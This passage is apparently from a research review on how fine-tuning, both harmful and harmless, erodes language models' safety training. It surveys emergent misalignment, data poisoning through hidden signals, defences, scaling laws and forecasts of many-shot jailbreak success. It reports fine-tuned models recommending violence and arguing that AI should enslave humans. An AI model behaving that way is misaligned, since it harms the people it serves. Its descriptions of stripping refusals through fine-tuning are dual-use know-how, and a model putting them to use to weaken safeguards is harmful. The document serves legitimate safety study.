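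Besides making a model comply with requests it used to refuse, fine-tuning can make it behave badly when nobody has asked it to. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without comments or explanations. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

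In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code did not cause the problem, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. They infer that the model responds to the intent the examples imply. If so, an example's effect would depend on the request as well as the answer, and a count of insecure programs would not capture this difference.

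Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. A developer who tracked only the harmful response rate could miss emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps. The log-probability of misaligned choices changed rapidly at first, whether the model was learning secure or insecure code. After about 40 steps, it kept rising steadily with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. The model improved at the coding task throughout, so stopping early would not neatly separate the skill from the misalignment.

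Changing the training schedule may not separate learning the narrow task from becoming broadly misaligned either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. Among runs that learned the task equally well, none was clearly better aligned in general. One reason may be that broad misalignment is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

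Reading the data carefully may not reveal the risk. Betley and colleagues also caused misalignment by fine-tuning on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. Many sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment with such numbers filtered out, in which sequences from a misaligned model could still make another model misaligned. Neither the quantity nor the visible content of such examples is enough to predict their effect.

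### Is safety training only a few tokens deep?

A common explanation for this fragility is that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with a refusal tends to complete it, but little in its training stops it from continuing once it has started to answer.

This would explain why so few examples are needed and why even harmless ones can weaken safety training. The model already knows about harmful subjects from pretraining, so fine-tuning would only have to make a compliant opening more likely. Harmless examples could do this too, since they nearly always begin with a direct answer.

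Guan and colleagues found some support for the idea when they compared harmless examples with answers of different lengths. Very short answers concentrate the training on the opening tokens. After training on 100 examples with answers of fewer than four tokens, Llama 2 became exceptionally harmful and refused much less often, at least on the one category of requests they tested. Its harmful answers were also very short, which limited their practical use.

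Later work suggests that the opening is only part of the explanation. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned models on 300 harmful examples. The models then complied with at least 97% of harmful requests on one benchmark, but a simple classifier could still use their activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The information needed to refuse was still there but no longer led to refusals, which fits the shallow account well.

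However, a fine-tuned Qwen model often produced harmful content even after it began to refuse. Tian and colleagues measured the probability that the model would open each answer with a refusal. For 32 requests, this probability was above 90%, and in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. The same thing happened in 52 of the 68 cases where the probability was between 60% and 90%.

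To test which parts of an answer a defence has to protect, the same study added training on eight fixed harmful requests during fine-tuning. One component of this training kept the first token's probabilities close to the original model's, and the other trained the model to refuse. The table gives the average success rate of harmful requests across five models and three benchmarks.

| Protection during fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeeded |
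|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Original first-token probabilities | 71.9% |
| The same, plus the first token of a refusal | 61.7% |
| The full refusal only | 43.3% |
| Original first-token probabilities plus the full refusal | 23.1% |

Protecting the first token helped, but protecting the whole refusal helped much more. This shows that a defence aimed only at the opening leaves most of the problem in place. It doesn't prove that the original safety training reached beyond the first few tokens, because the 300 harmful examples trained the models on complete harmful answers and may have taught them to return to harmful content even after a refusal.

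### Do defences raise the dose or flatten the response?

As with many-shot prompting, a defence against fine-tuning could only delay failure by raising the number of harmful examples needed, or it could make each extra example do less damage. Telling these effects apart requires tests with different numbers of harmful examples, but most studies report results for only one number.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, come closest to measuring a dose curve for harmful examples. They treat the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and borrow methods designed to prevent it. They first gave Llama 2 7B their own safety training, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems. They varied the share of harmful examples while keeping the total fixed.

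Three of the defences that they tested at several doses work as follows:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal activations on the user's data close to those of the safety-trained model.
- Lisa alternates between training on the user's data and training on safety data.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some harmful requests along with the safety-trained model's outputs, and penalises the new model for departing from them.

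The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on three benchmarks.

| Defence | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

LwF raised the dose needed to weaken safety training, holding completely at 10% but failing at 20%. DER and Lisa flattened the response to increasing doses, at least up to 30%. LwF and DER looked equally good at 10%, so a test at that dose alone could not have shown that LwF would fail at 20% and DER would not. DER might likewise collapse somewhere beyond 30%.

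The undefended model lost most of its safety even with no harmful data, which suggests that its initial safety training was much weaker than a commercial model's. The defences may therefore work differently on models with more thorough training. DER and LwF also made the model refuse more safe requests that merely looked harmful. With 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of these requests with DER and 3.0% with LwF, compared with 1.3% with no defence.

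Lisa did much worse in Tian and colleagues' tests, where the fine-tuning data were entirely harmful. On average, 47% of harmful requests succeeded, although the dataset contained only 300 harmful examples, compared with about 500 in the 10% condition above. The gap may be due to the higher share of harmful data, a learning rate four times as high, or the different models and benchmarks. The number of harmful examples therefore can't be compared across defence studies without accounting for such differences.

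Tian and colleagues' own defence, SafeHold, combines the two components that worked best together in their tests. With SafeHold, harmful requests succeeded 36.3% of the time after one pass over the harmful data and 23.1% after two. Every step also trained the model on refusals to the eight fixed requests, so the second pass doubled the safety training too, and the drop does not show that more harmful data makes the model safer. The experiment did not vary the number of distinct harmful examples, so it does not show how many it would take to overcome the defence.

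Even a small amount of safety data can be effective in these methods. DER did almost as well with 50 stored safety examples as with 250, allowing 3.5% of harmful requests to succeed instead of 2.3%. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five safety examples reduced the harmfulness caused by their selected harmless outliers. The content of the safety examples mattered too. Adding more examples with explicit refusals kept improving safety, while adding more from a collection with many neutral answers sometimes made it slightly worse.

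Nearly all of these defences require control over the fine-tuning process. A company that trains models on its customers' data can add refusals to every training step, but someone who downloads a model's weights can leave them out. Of the five existing defences that Tian and colleagues compared with their own, only Vaccine works entirely by strengthening the model before anyone fine-tunes it. After the model was trained on the 300 harmful examples, 93.9% of harmful requests succeeded with Vaccine, compared with 95.1% with no defence.

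## Has a power law been found for safety loss during fine-tuning?

No known power law describes how a model's refusals decline as it trains on more harmful examples or for more steps. Researchers have fitted power laws to the general knowledge that a model forgets during fine-tuning, but those fits don't cover refusals. Two other laws cover safety training, but their exponents were derived mathematically, and no known experiment has measured them.

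| Law | What varies | What it predicts | Did the study measure safety? | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting (2024) | Number of weights trained, number of steps | Drift from the original model's predictions on encyclopedia text | On 50 prompts, outside the fit | Fitted |
| Forgetting (2025) | Amount of new text, model size, share of pretraining data mixed in | NLL of pretraining text | No | Fitted |
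| Elasticity (2024) | Sizes of the datasets already learned | Change in the model's fit to each dataset | Yes, without fitting the law | Derived: −1 |
| Fourth-power law (2026) | Training time | Rise in the NLL of safe answers | Only after training had ended | Derived: 4 |

### Forgetting general text

If refusing is a skill like any other, a law for forgetting in general might also describe the loss of refusals. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fitted such a law to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on either OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, or news articles from September 2023. The experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller number of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many weights are added, and it ranged from 8 to 256, or from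 about 20 million to 640 million trained weights.

To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski recorded which token the original model predicted at each point in a set of Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model's average negative log-likelihood (NLL) for those tokens shows how far it has drifted from the original. This measure detects changes that can be missed by comparing test scores. On a multiple-choice science test, a model fine-tuned on OpenOrca scored 52.0%, close to the original's 54.1%, but it chose the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions.

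The fitted law is a power law with a constant added:

forgetting = ceiling − c · [(a/W)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ

Here W is the number of trained weights and T is the number of steps. The formula explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on OpenOrca and 98% on the news articles. For OpenOrca, α is 0.035 and β is 0.147, but both must be interpreted together with the outer exponent ρ, which is 7.7. At rank 8, the published constants imply that doubling the steps closes about a third of the remaining distance to the ceiling, while doubling the trained weights closes about a tenth.

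Forgetting also rose almost linearly as the model's loss on the new data fell. Kalajdzievski concludes that stopping early or training fewer weights cannot avoid forgetting if the model must learn the new data equally well. With other fine-tuning methods on OpenOrca, the linear fit explained only 19% of the variation, while the formula in W and T explained 87%.

The safety check was much smaller. Kalajdzievski read the answers that the original model and the rank-8 fine-tuned models gave to 50 harmful requests. The original model refused 32 of them, the model trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. In the published examples, the prompt already contained the opening words of a compliant answer, which may be why even the original model refused so few. Three counts from three models are too few to show the shape of a curve.

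The refusal counts give some reason to doubt that the forgetting law also applies to refusals. After 260 steps at rank 8, the fitted formulas put forgetting at about 0.97 for the news model and 0.87 for the OpenOrca model. The news model had therefore drifted further on encyclopedia text, yet it kept more of its refusals. The gap of eight refusals in 50 could be chance, but it is plausible that OpenOrca would weaken refusals more, because it trains a model to follow instructions and a harmful request is also an instruction.

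The law also misses the fastest damage because Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 steps, when the learning rate was still warming up. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on harmful examples, its harmful response rate had reached 80% after 25 steps.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a law to a much larger set of experiments. They trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text. The amount of new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and up to 5% of the training mixture came from the original pretraining data. Their law is

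NLL after = NLL before + A · D^β / [(1 + B·p) · M]^α + E

where both NLLs are for pretraining text, D is the number of new tokens, M is the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. More new text causes more forgetting because the model trains for longer before it stops improving. The exponent β ranged from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for books, so ten times as much text multiplies the middle term by 1.3 for Wikipedia and by 3 for books.

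The formula's constants imply that using 1% pretraining data (p = 1%) halves the middle term for Wikipedia and reduces it by a factor of about 28 for mathematics, which is much less like the pretraining data. The average error was 0.49%, and it stayed below 1% when Bethune and colleagues fitted the law to smaller models and datasets and used it to predict larger ones. However, these errors are percentages of the whole NLL, most of which the formula takes as given from before fine-tuning, so they would be larger as percentages of the forgetting alone.

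These base models had no safety training, so they had no refusals to lose. A developer might still hope that a small share of refusals would protect safety the way a small share of pretraining data protects general knowledge. Whether it would depends on the rest of the dataset, since a small share of refusals gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only slight protection against harmful examples in Qi and colleagues' tests.

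*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) suggests that the constants in forgetting laws could act as warning signs of fragile safety training. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of safety. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on just ten harmful examples, the updates directly changed the activation patterns that its refusals depend on.

### Elasticity and the size of the dataset

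A model sees far more data in pretraining than in safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this imbalance makes safety training easy to undo. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity", and they derive it from the link between prediction and compression:

1. Storing a token that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore compress it well, and its NLL measures how well.
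2. Suppose that one model compresses all its training data together. Its probabilities are then an average over the datasets, weighted by their size.
3. That average lies very close to the distribution of the largest dataset. A small shift there costs almost nothing, just as a small step from the bottom of a bowl barely changes the height. The average lies further from the distribution of a small dataset, where the same shift has a much larger effect.
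4. When a little new data shifts the average, the model's fit to the small dataset therefore changes faster than its fit to the large one. The ratio between the two rates is roughly the ratio of the datasets' sizes.

For both datasets, the change in the model's fit is thus roughly inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less and the number of harmful examples corresponds to the force. This relationship is a power law with an exponent of −1, but in the size of the earlier datasets rather than the number of harmful examples.

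The proof assumes that the probabilities of responses follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same constants in every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory. The assumption in step 2 that the model is trained on all the data together is at least as important, because a real developer trains on the pretraining data first and the new data last. Under joint training, the change in fit to the safety data is proportional to the amount of new data divided by the amount of pretraining data. Adding ten examples to trillions of tokens would then do almost nothing, but in practice ten examples can remove most refusals. The derivation may explain why safety training is more fragile than pretraining, but it does not explain why so few examples are enough to undo it.

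Another problem is that a higher "normalised compression rate" means better compression in the paper's equation, but the text beneath it treats a lower rate as better. In the theorem, the rate rises for both datasets as new data arrive, so by the equation, new data would improve the fit to the safety data. The ratio between the two changes is the same under either reading, but the claim that the fit gets worse holds only if a lower rate is better.

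The experiments test elasticity in general rather than the exponent. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. Training a model back towards an earlier version gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

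Another set of experiments comes closer to showing how safety declines as the number of unsafe examples grows. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at the start and more slowly later. More pretraining had a similar effect on TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released versions from different stages of pretraining. Ji and colleagues did not fit a formula to the decline in any of these experiments.

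Models that had trained on more safe answers lost their safety faster and ended up less safe, which fits the spring analogy poorly. If a larger dataset acts as a stiffer spring, 10,000 safe answers should have resisted the unsafe ones better than 1,000 did. A model that starts with a higher safety score has further to fall, which may explain the faster decline but not the lower final score.

### How a fourth power could arise

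In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why harmless data can weaken safety training. A model has billions of weights, and safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in which those weights can move. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on an unrelated task still moves the weights in those directions because the path of training bends, even though such a task should almost never push exactly that way.

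They define safety loss as the rise in the average NLL of the answers that a perfectly safe model would give, and they assume that the original model is perfectly safe. The loss is then zero at the start and cannot go below zero, so the starting point is the bottom of a bowl. If s is the distance moved in a sensitive direction, the loss close to the bottom is approximately

safety loss ≈ ½ λ s²

where λ is the curvature, or how steeply the bowl rises in that direction. Doubling the distance makes the loss four times as large.

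Training time t is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far. When the data push directly on the sensitive direction, s grows in proportion to t, so the safety loss grows as t².

When there is no direct push at first, the bending takes over. A toy model with two weights shows how. Let u be a weight that matters for the new task and s one that matters for safety, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −u − c·u·s. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers this loss:

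- The push on u is 1 + c·s, which is 1 at the start, so u grows roughly as t.
- The push on s is c·u, which is zero at the start. As u grows, the push becomes about c·t, so s grows roughly as ½ c t².

Putting this s into the formula for the bowl gives

safety loss ≈ ½ λ · (½ c t²)² = λ c² t⁴ / 8

Training on the new task creates a push on the safety weight that was not there at first. Because this push grows steadily, the weight moves by an amount proportional to the square of training time. The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and so with the fourth power of training time. Each doubling of training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16, compared with 4 when the data push directly on safety.

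| Training time | Loss with a direct push (t²) | Loss from bending alone (t⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

This curve covers only the beginning of training. It starts at zero and gets steeper, whereas the many-shot curve flattens as shots are added.

The t² case probably applies to harmful fine-tuning, because the measurements in *RefusalGuard* suggest that examples of harmful compliance push directly against refusals. The t⁴ case is meant for harmless data whose first updates don't affect safety.

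### Gaps in the proof

Springer and colleagues require three conditions for the fourth-power law. Safety must depend on a few directions of sharp curvature in the model's weights, the first updates must barely move the weights in those directions, and the fine-tuning loss must steer later updates towards them. They present the result as a lower bound, meaning that the safety loss grows at least as fast as some multiple of t⁴ early in training.

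The proof does not quite establish the bound. The formula for the bowl is an approximation whose error can be as large as some multiple of t³, so the proof gives a bound of the form A·t⁴ − B·t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴. If A and B are both 1, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative and so rules nothing out. The bound becomes useful only once t exceeds B/A, and by then the approximations behind it may no longer be accurate.

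The toy model shows that the law can fail under these conditions. Suppose safety depends on s − ½ c u² instead of on s alone, so that the safety loss is ½ λ (s − ½ c u²)². All three conditions still hold at the start. But the safety loss is zero along the curve s = ½ c u², and training moves the weights almost exactly along this curve, so the loss grows only as t⁸.

An appendix to the paper partly addresses this by letting the sensitive directions rotate during training. The correction for rotation grows as t², as does the movement it corrects, so the fourth power holds only if the curvature is strong enough to outweigh the correction. Nobody has measured whether it is in a real language model. The derivation shows that curvature can carry harmless fine-tuning into sensitive directions, but the exponent of 4 needs a further assumption about the shape of the safe region.

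### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues ran experiments on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They first used 100 safe answers to estimate how sensitive the models' safe behavior was to movement in different directions. A small number of directions accounted for most of the sensitivity, as the first condition requires.

They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

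| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
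| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA scores for Llama are below the original model's. A difference of 0.01 is negligible, so in those two cases fine-tuning on harmless data had no visible effect on safety.

Springer and colleagues also computed an "overlap score" for each fine-tuned model by applying essentially the bowl formula to the actual weight changes. The score measures how far the weights moved in the sensitive directions. When all the weights were trained, the score was generally higher for datasets that did more damage. The exception was the set of Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety, which scored about as low as the harmless datasets.

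With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness in the same way, so developers who use LoRA cannot rely on it. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes sensitivities measured on the original model no longer reliable. They also suspect that this kind of score misses the effect of bending, which takes too much computation to calculate directly. The score also requires the final weight changes, so it could flag a risky model before anyone tests its answers, but only after training.

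These experiments bear on the first half of the derivation, which links movement in sensitive directions to lost safety, but they do not test how that movement grows with time. Each model has one score, taken at the end of training, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports safety over time or a fitted exponent.

Springer and colleagues cite the sudden safety failures in earlier studies as support for the fourth-power law. This is weak evidence, because the harmful response rate could also jump under a t² law, or even if the log odds of refusing fell linearly.

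### Disrupted routing

Under a rival account, fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge of what is harmful intact but breaks the link from that knowledge to a refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, call this link "routing" and place it in the last layers of the network. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both as released and after extra training on 256 or 10,000 refusals. The extra training cut the harmful response rate to zero, from 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. They then fine-tuned every version on harmless Alpaca examples.

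| Model and extra refusals | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

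When all the weights were trained, 100 harmless examples caused most of the safety loss, and in five of the six cases the harmful response rate was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100. With LoRA, the rate rose in all six cases. A single formula in the number of examples could describe both patterns only if its constants depended on the training method, and a power law that only rises could not describe the decline seen when all the weights were trained.

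The rates may be lower after 5,000 examples because the models had become less capable, rather than safer. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores this low may be unable to write a usefully harmful answer.

The fourth-power law covers only early training, so these results do not contradict it. With five passes over the data and batches of 20, training on even 100 examples takes 25 steps, and most of the safety loss had happened by then. Any acceleration would have to occur within those steps.

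Guo and colleagues also question whether safety loss comes mainly from particular examples that conflict with safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly their updates conflicted with safety and trained the released Llama model on the 100 with the least conflict. With one ranking method, the model's harmful response rate was still 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. Earlier experiments with Llama 2 had found almost no harm from 100 random examples, so the model and the training settings evidently matter a great deal.

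The best evidence for routing is how easily refusals came back. Ten safety examples reduced the harmful response rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any further training, starting each answer with a few words of refusal cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals. The model must have kept most of what it needed to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with elasticity, because a model drawn back towards its pretrained behaviour should not return to refusing after ten examples.

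The evidence for where the damage occurs is weaker. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. But the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would work wherever the damage had occurred.

They also measured curvature for safe answers, much as Springer and colleagues did. In one part of the last layer, it rose 11-fold after 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This measure uses the gradients of a fixed refusal, which tend to grow as the model becomes less sure of it. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused some of the increase, rather than resulted from it. Either way, a formula that treats the curvature as constant may hold for only a small part of this training.

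Routing explains why safety can fail quickly and recover quickly, but the explanation doesn't include an equation. Guo and colleagues propose two stages: an early collapse in the last layers and a slower decline as changes build up over thousands of examples. If they are right, a single exponent would not describe both stages.

### Direct measurements of safety during fine-tuning

Several studies have measured safety at more than one dose or at several points in training, which a direct fit would require. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained models on 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. Its comparison across three benchmarks includes Llama 3.1 8B at 25 and 100 examples, and two other models only at 50. A power law with no floor always fits two points from one model, so two points cannot test whether safety loss follows a power law.

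The same study shows how much a fitted curve could depend on the measure of safety. It scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests both by whether the model refused and by whether a separate safety classifier labelled the answer safe. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 answers, about 11%.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) tracked harmfulness throughout training in 72 runs on models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, but the size of the increase varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Llama 2 model with the Vaccine defence went from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate. Six defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. A Zephyr model with the VAA defence never exceeded 0.069, although it was less capable to begin with.

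Harmfulness did not always rise steadily. In a Qwen3 model with VAA, it peaked at 0.363, then fell to 0.241, while the model's general capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A formula for harmfulness over a whole training run would therefore need to account for lost capability as well as lost refusals. The NLL of a refusal might give a simpler curve, because it does not depend on whether the model can still write a competent harmful answer.

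Testing the derived exponents directly would take fairly little compute. An experimenter would fine-tune one model at a very low learning rate, save it after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and measure the rise in the NLL of a fixed set of refusals. The slope of that rise on a log-log plot is the exponent.

The learning rate would have to stay constant. Many training runs begin with a warm-up in which it increases steadily from zero, so the total training time t grows as the square of the number of steps. Plotted against steps, a t² law then looks like a fourth power and a t⁴ law like an eighth. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use optimisers that rescale each update. With both factors controlled, the derivation predicts a slope of 2 for openly harmful examples and 4 for harmless ones that do not affect safety at the start.

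## How well do fitted curves predict cases they were not fitted to?

Forecasts of misbehaviour are most accurate for repeated attempts at the same request. From 1,000 attempts, researchers have predicted the success rate after about 10,000 attempts to within five percentage points on average. For many-shot prompting, the main test of forecasting used small models trained on artificial text, and which curve did best depended on how much of the data the researchers fitted. Researchers can rank fine-tuning datasets by risk in advance, but no known study has predicted how much safety a model would lose and then checked the prediction.

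### A good fit is not a forecast

A curve can pass close to its data because its form is right, or because it has enough adjustable constants to match the points even if its form is wrong. Researchers can distinguish these cases by fitting the curve to part of the data and comparing its predictions with the rest.

Anil and colleagues argue that their power laws can forecast how long a prompt an attack needs, but they report no test on data left out of the fit. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* reports such a test for models trained from scratch on artificial text. It fits four curves to the first part of each learning curve and measures the error on the rest, dividing the typical error in the predicted probability by the average true probability. The table shows the results averaged over five model sizes. The last column shows the error when the whole learning curve was used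 for fitting.

| Curve | First 5% fitted | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 4.9% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Power law | 6.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | 8.1% | 6.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Bounded power law | 11.4% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

The Bayesian law forecast best from very little data, even though it fitted whole curves slightly worse than the other three forms. With 10% of the curve, the ordinary power law forecast just as well, and with 20% all four forms were about equally good.

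A second version of the Bayesian law shows more clearly that fitting whole curves well does not guarantee good forecasts. It allowed a separate probability for every pairing of the five text generators, which gave it 31 constants, compared with 16 in the version above. It fitted whole curves as well as the other forms did, but its forecasts from the first 5% of each curve were off by 18.2%, the worst result. The bounded power law also has more constants than the ordinary one, which may be why it did so badly with few points.

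These models had no refusals to overcome, so their curves began to rise with the first examples. A safety-trained model may give almost no harmful answers with up to eight shots, so the first 5% of its curve would contain very little information. The researchers trained some of the models to suppress certain generators, but published only fits to the whole curves for those models. They write in the abstract that Bayesian laws accurately predict when suppressed behaviour will return, but their evidence is that the laws fit curves that already include the return.

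In the paper's results on seven real models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion weights, the size of the error depended more on the model than on the formula. The average error of the fits was 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.4% for the bounded power law and 16.8% for the ordinary power law. Across models, the error ranged from about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 29% for Gemma 2B.

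The fits were worst for compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that developers most need to forecast. On HarmBench, where the measure was only the probability of a short compliant opening, the power law's error ranged from 20% for Llama 3.1 8B to 123% for Gemma 2B. On the yes-or-no personality questions, none of the fitted forms had an error above 11% for any model. Part of the gap may come from how the error is calculated, since a small absolute miss becomes a large percentage when the true probability is close to zero.

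### A forecast from Claude 2.0's harmful response rates

A simple forecasting test is to fit a curve to the harmful response rates that Anil and colleagues published for Claude 2.0 at 8 and 32 shots, then use it to predict the rate at 205 shots. The calculation below is original to this report.

For a power law with no floor, the quantity to fit is minus the logarithm of the rate. For requests about deception, the rates of 1.17% and 18.36% give 4.45 and 1.70. The exponent is the logarithm of their ratio divided by the logarithm of 4, because the number of shots rose fourfold, and it comes to 0.70. At 205 shots the fitted value is

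1.70 × (205/32)^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47

which corresponds to a rate of 63%. The observed rate was 73%.

The table also gives predictions from an S-shaped curve through the same two points. On this curve, each doubling of the number of shots adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a harmful answer.

| Category | Power law, 205 shots | S-shaped curve, 205 shots | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 63% | 92% | 73% |
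| Discrimination | 36% | 70% | 68% |
| Violence and hate | 21% | 48% | 39% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | no fit possible | no fit possible | 57% |

The power law underestimated all three rates it could predict, including discrimination by 32 percentage points. Adding a floor would lower its predictions further. The S-shaped curve came closer for discrimination and for violence and hate but overshot in every case, by 19 points for deception. A developer who trusted either curve could have been badly wrong, and could not have used the two fitted points to choose between them, because both curves pass through those points exactly.

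Neither curve can be fitted to the results for illegal or regulated goods starting at eight shots, because the rate there was zero, which has no finite logarithm. If the fit starts at 16 shots instead, the power law predicts 85%, which is 28 percentage points too high.

The starting points are also very uncertain. Each rate appears to be based on 256 answers, so the figures at eight shots reflect only three harmful answers for deception, two for discrimination and one for violence and hate. One fewer harmful answer about discrimination would have raised the power law's prediction from 36% to 42%. That is still far below 68%, so random variation at the first point is unlikely to explain the whole error.

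This tests only the harmful response rates. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) could still follow a power law even though the rates do not.

### From small models to large ones

A formula that covered several model sizes would let a developer test a small model and predict how a larger one will behave. Fitting a separate bounded power law to each of four sizes takes 16 constants. The double scaling law in the appendix to Anil and colleagues' paper adds a term for model size and covers all four with six constants, which makes it much easier to prove wrong.

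The double law adds the effect of model size to the effect of the number of shots, so it predicts that the gap in NLL between a small and a large model is the same at every number of shots. This is plausible for long answers, where the small model might always assign a lower probability to the exact wording. It is implausible for yes-or-no questions if enough shots bring every model's NLL close to zero, because the gap would then have to shrink.

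This may be why the double law fitted the tests of truthfulness and school mathematics but not the psychopathy questions, where the bounded law fitted each model size separately. The failure matters because, of the three tests, only the psychopathy questions concerned harmful behaviour.

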